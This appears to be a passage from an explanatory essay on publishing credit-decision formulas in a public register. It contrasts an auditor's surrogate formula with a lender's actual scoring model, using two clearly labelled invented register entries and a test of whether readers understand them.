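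Keeping a formula secret may not prevent gaming. A loan broker who can submit trial applications can find a simple income threshold in about ten attempts, using the same method as an auditor. Ordinary applicants can't do this, so secrecy can favour people with professional help.

### Two sample register entries

A public register should make it obvious whether a formula is a surrogate or the model itself. An entry for the invented lender might read as follows, with invented test results:

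> An independent auditor fitted this formula to the decisions of credit model version 4. It is not the model itself. The formula accepts applicants whose yearly income is above 30,000, or above 45,000 if they live in District 7. The formula and the model made the same decision on all 3,000 new applications that we chose at random, so we are 95% confident that they differ on no more than about 1 in 1,000 applications of this kind. We tested another 300 applications from District 7 and found no differences, so the 95% limit there is about 1 in 100. All the applications we tested came from adults with incomes between 10,000 and 150,000. We did not test how the model reaches its decisions. Loan officers overturn about one refusal in ten.

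For a second invented lender, whose formula is the model, the entry needs a different kind of error figure. The formula cannot disagree with itself, but the lender may apply it incorrectly, and its predictions may be wrong:

> This formula is the lender's credit score model, version 2. Applicants get 1 point for every 1,000 of yearly income, up to 60 points, and lose 15 points if they missed any loan payment in the past year. The lender accepts applicants with 30 points or more. We recalculated 3,000 randomly chosen scores from the original applications, and all of them matched the lender's records, so we are 95% confident that the lender miscalculates no more than about 1 in 1,000 scores. Of the accepted applicants, 4 in 100 failed to repay. We do not know how many refused applicants would have repaid. This entry covers personal loans only and expires when the lender changes the points or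 the pass mark.

The first entry leaves out any claim that the model "uses" the formula or refuses people "because" of their district, since the auditor tested only the model's decisions. The second entry can show exactly how an applicant lost points.

Before publishing either entry, the government should check that readers understand it. Barez and colleagues measure an explanation's usefulness by how much it improves people's predictions of a model's behaviour. If readers correctly predict 60% of decisions without the entry and 90% with it, the improvement is 30 percentage points. The test for the first entry should include the case of a District 7 resident who earns 40,000, because a reader who skims the entry might remember only the lower threshold.
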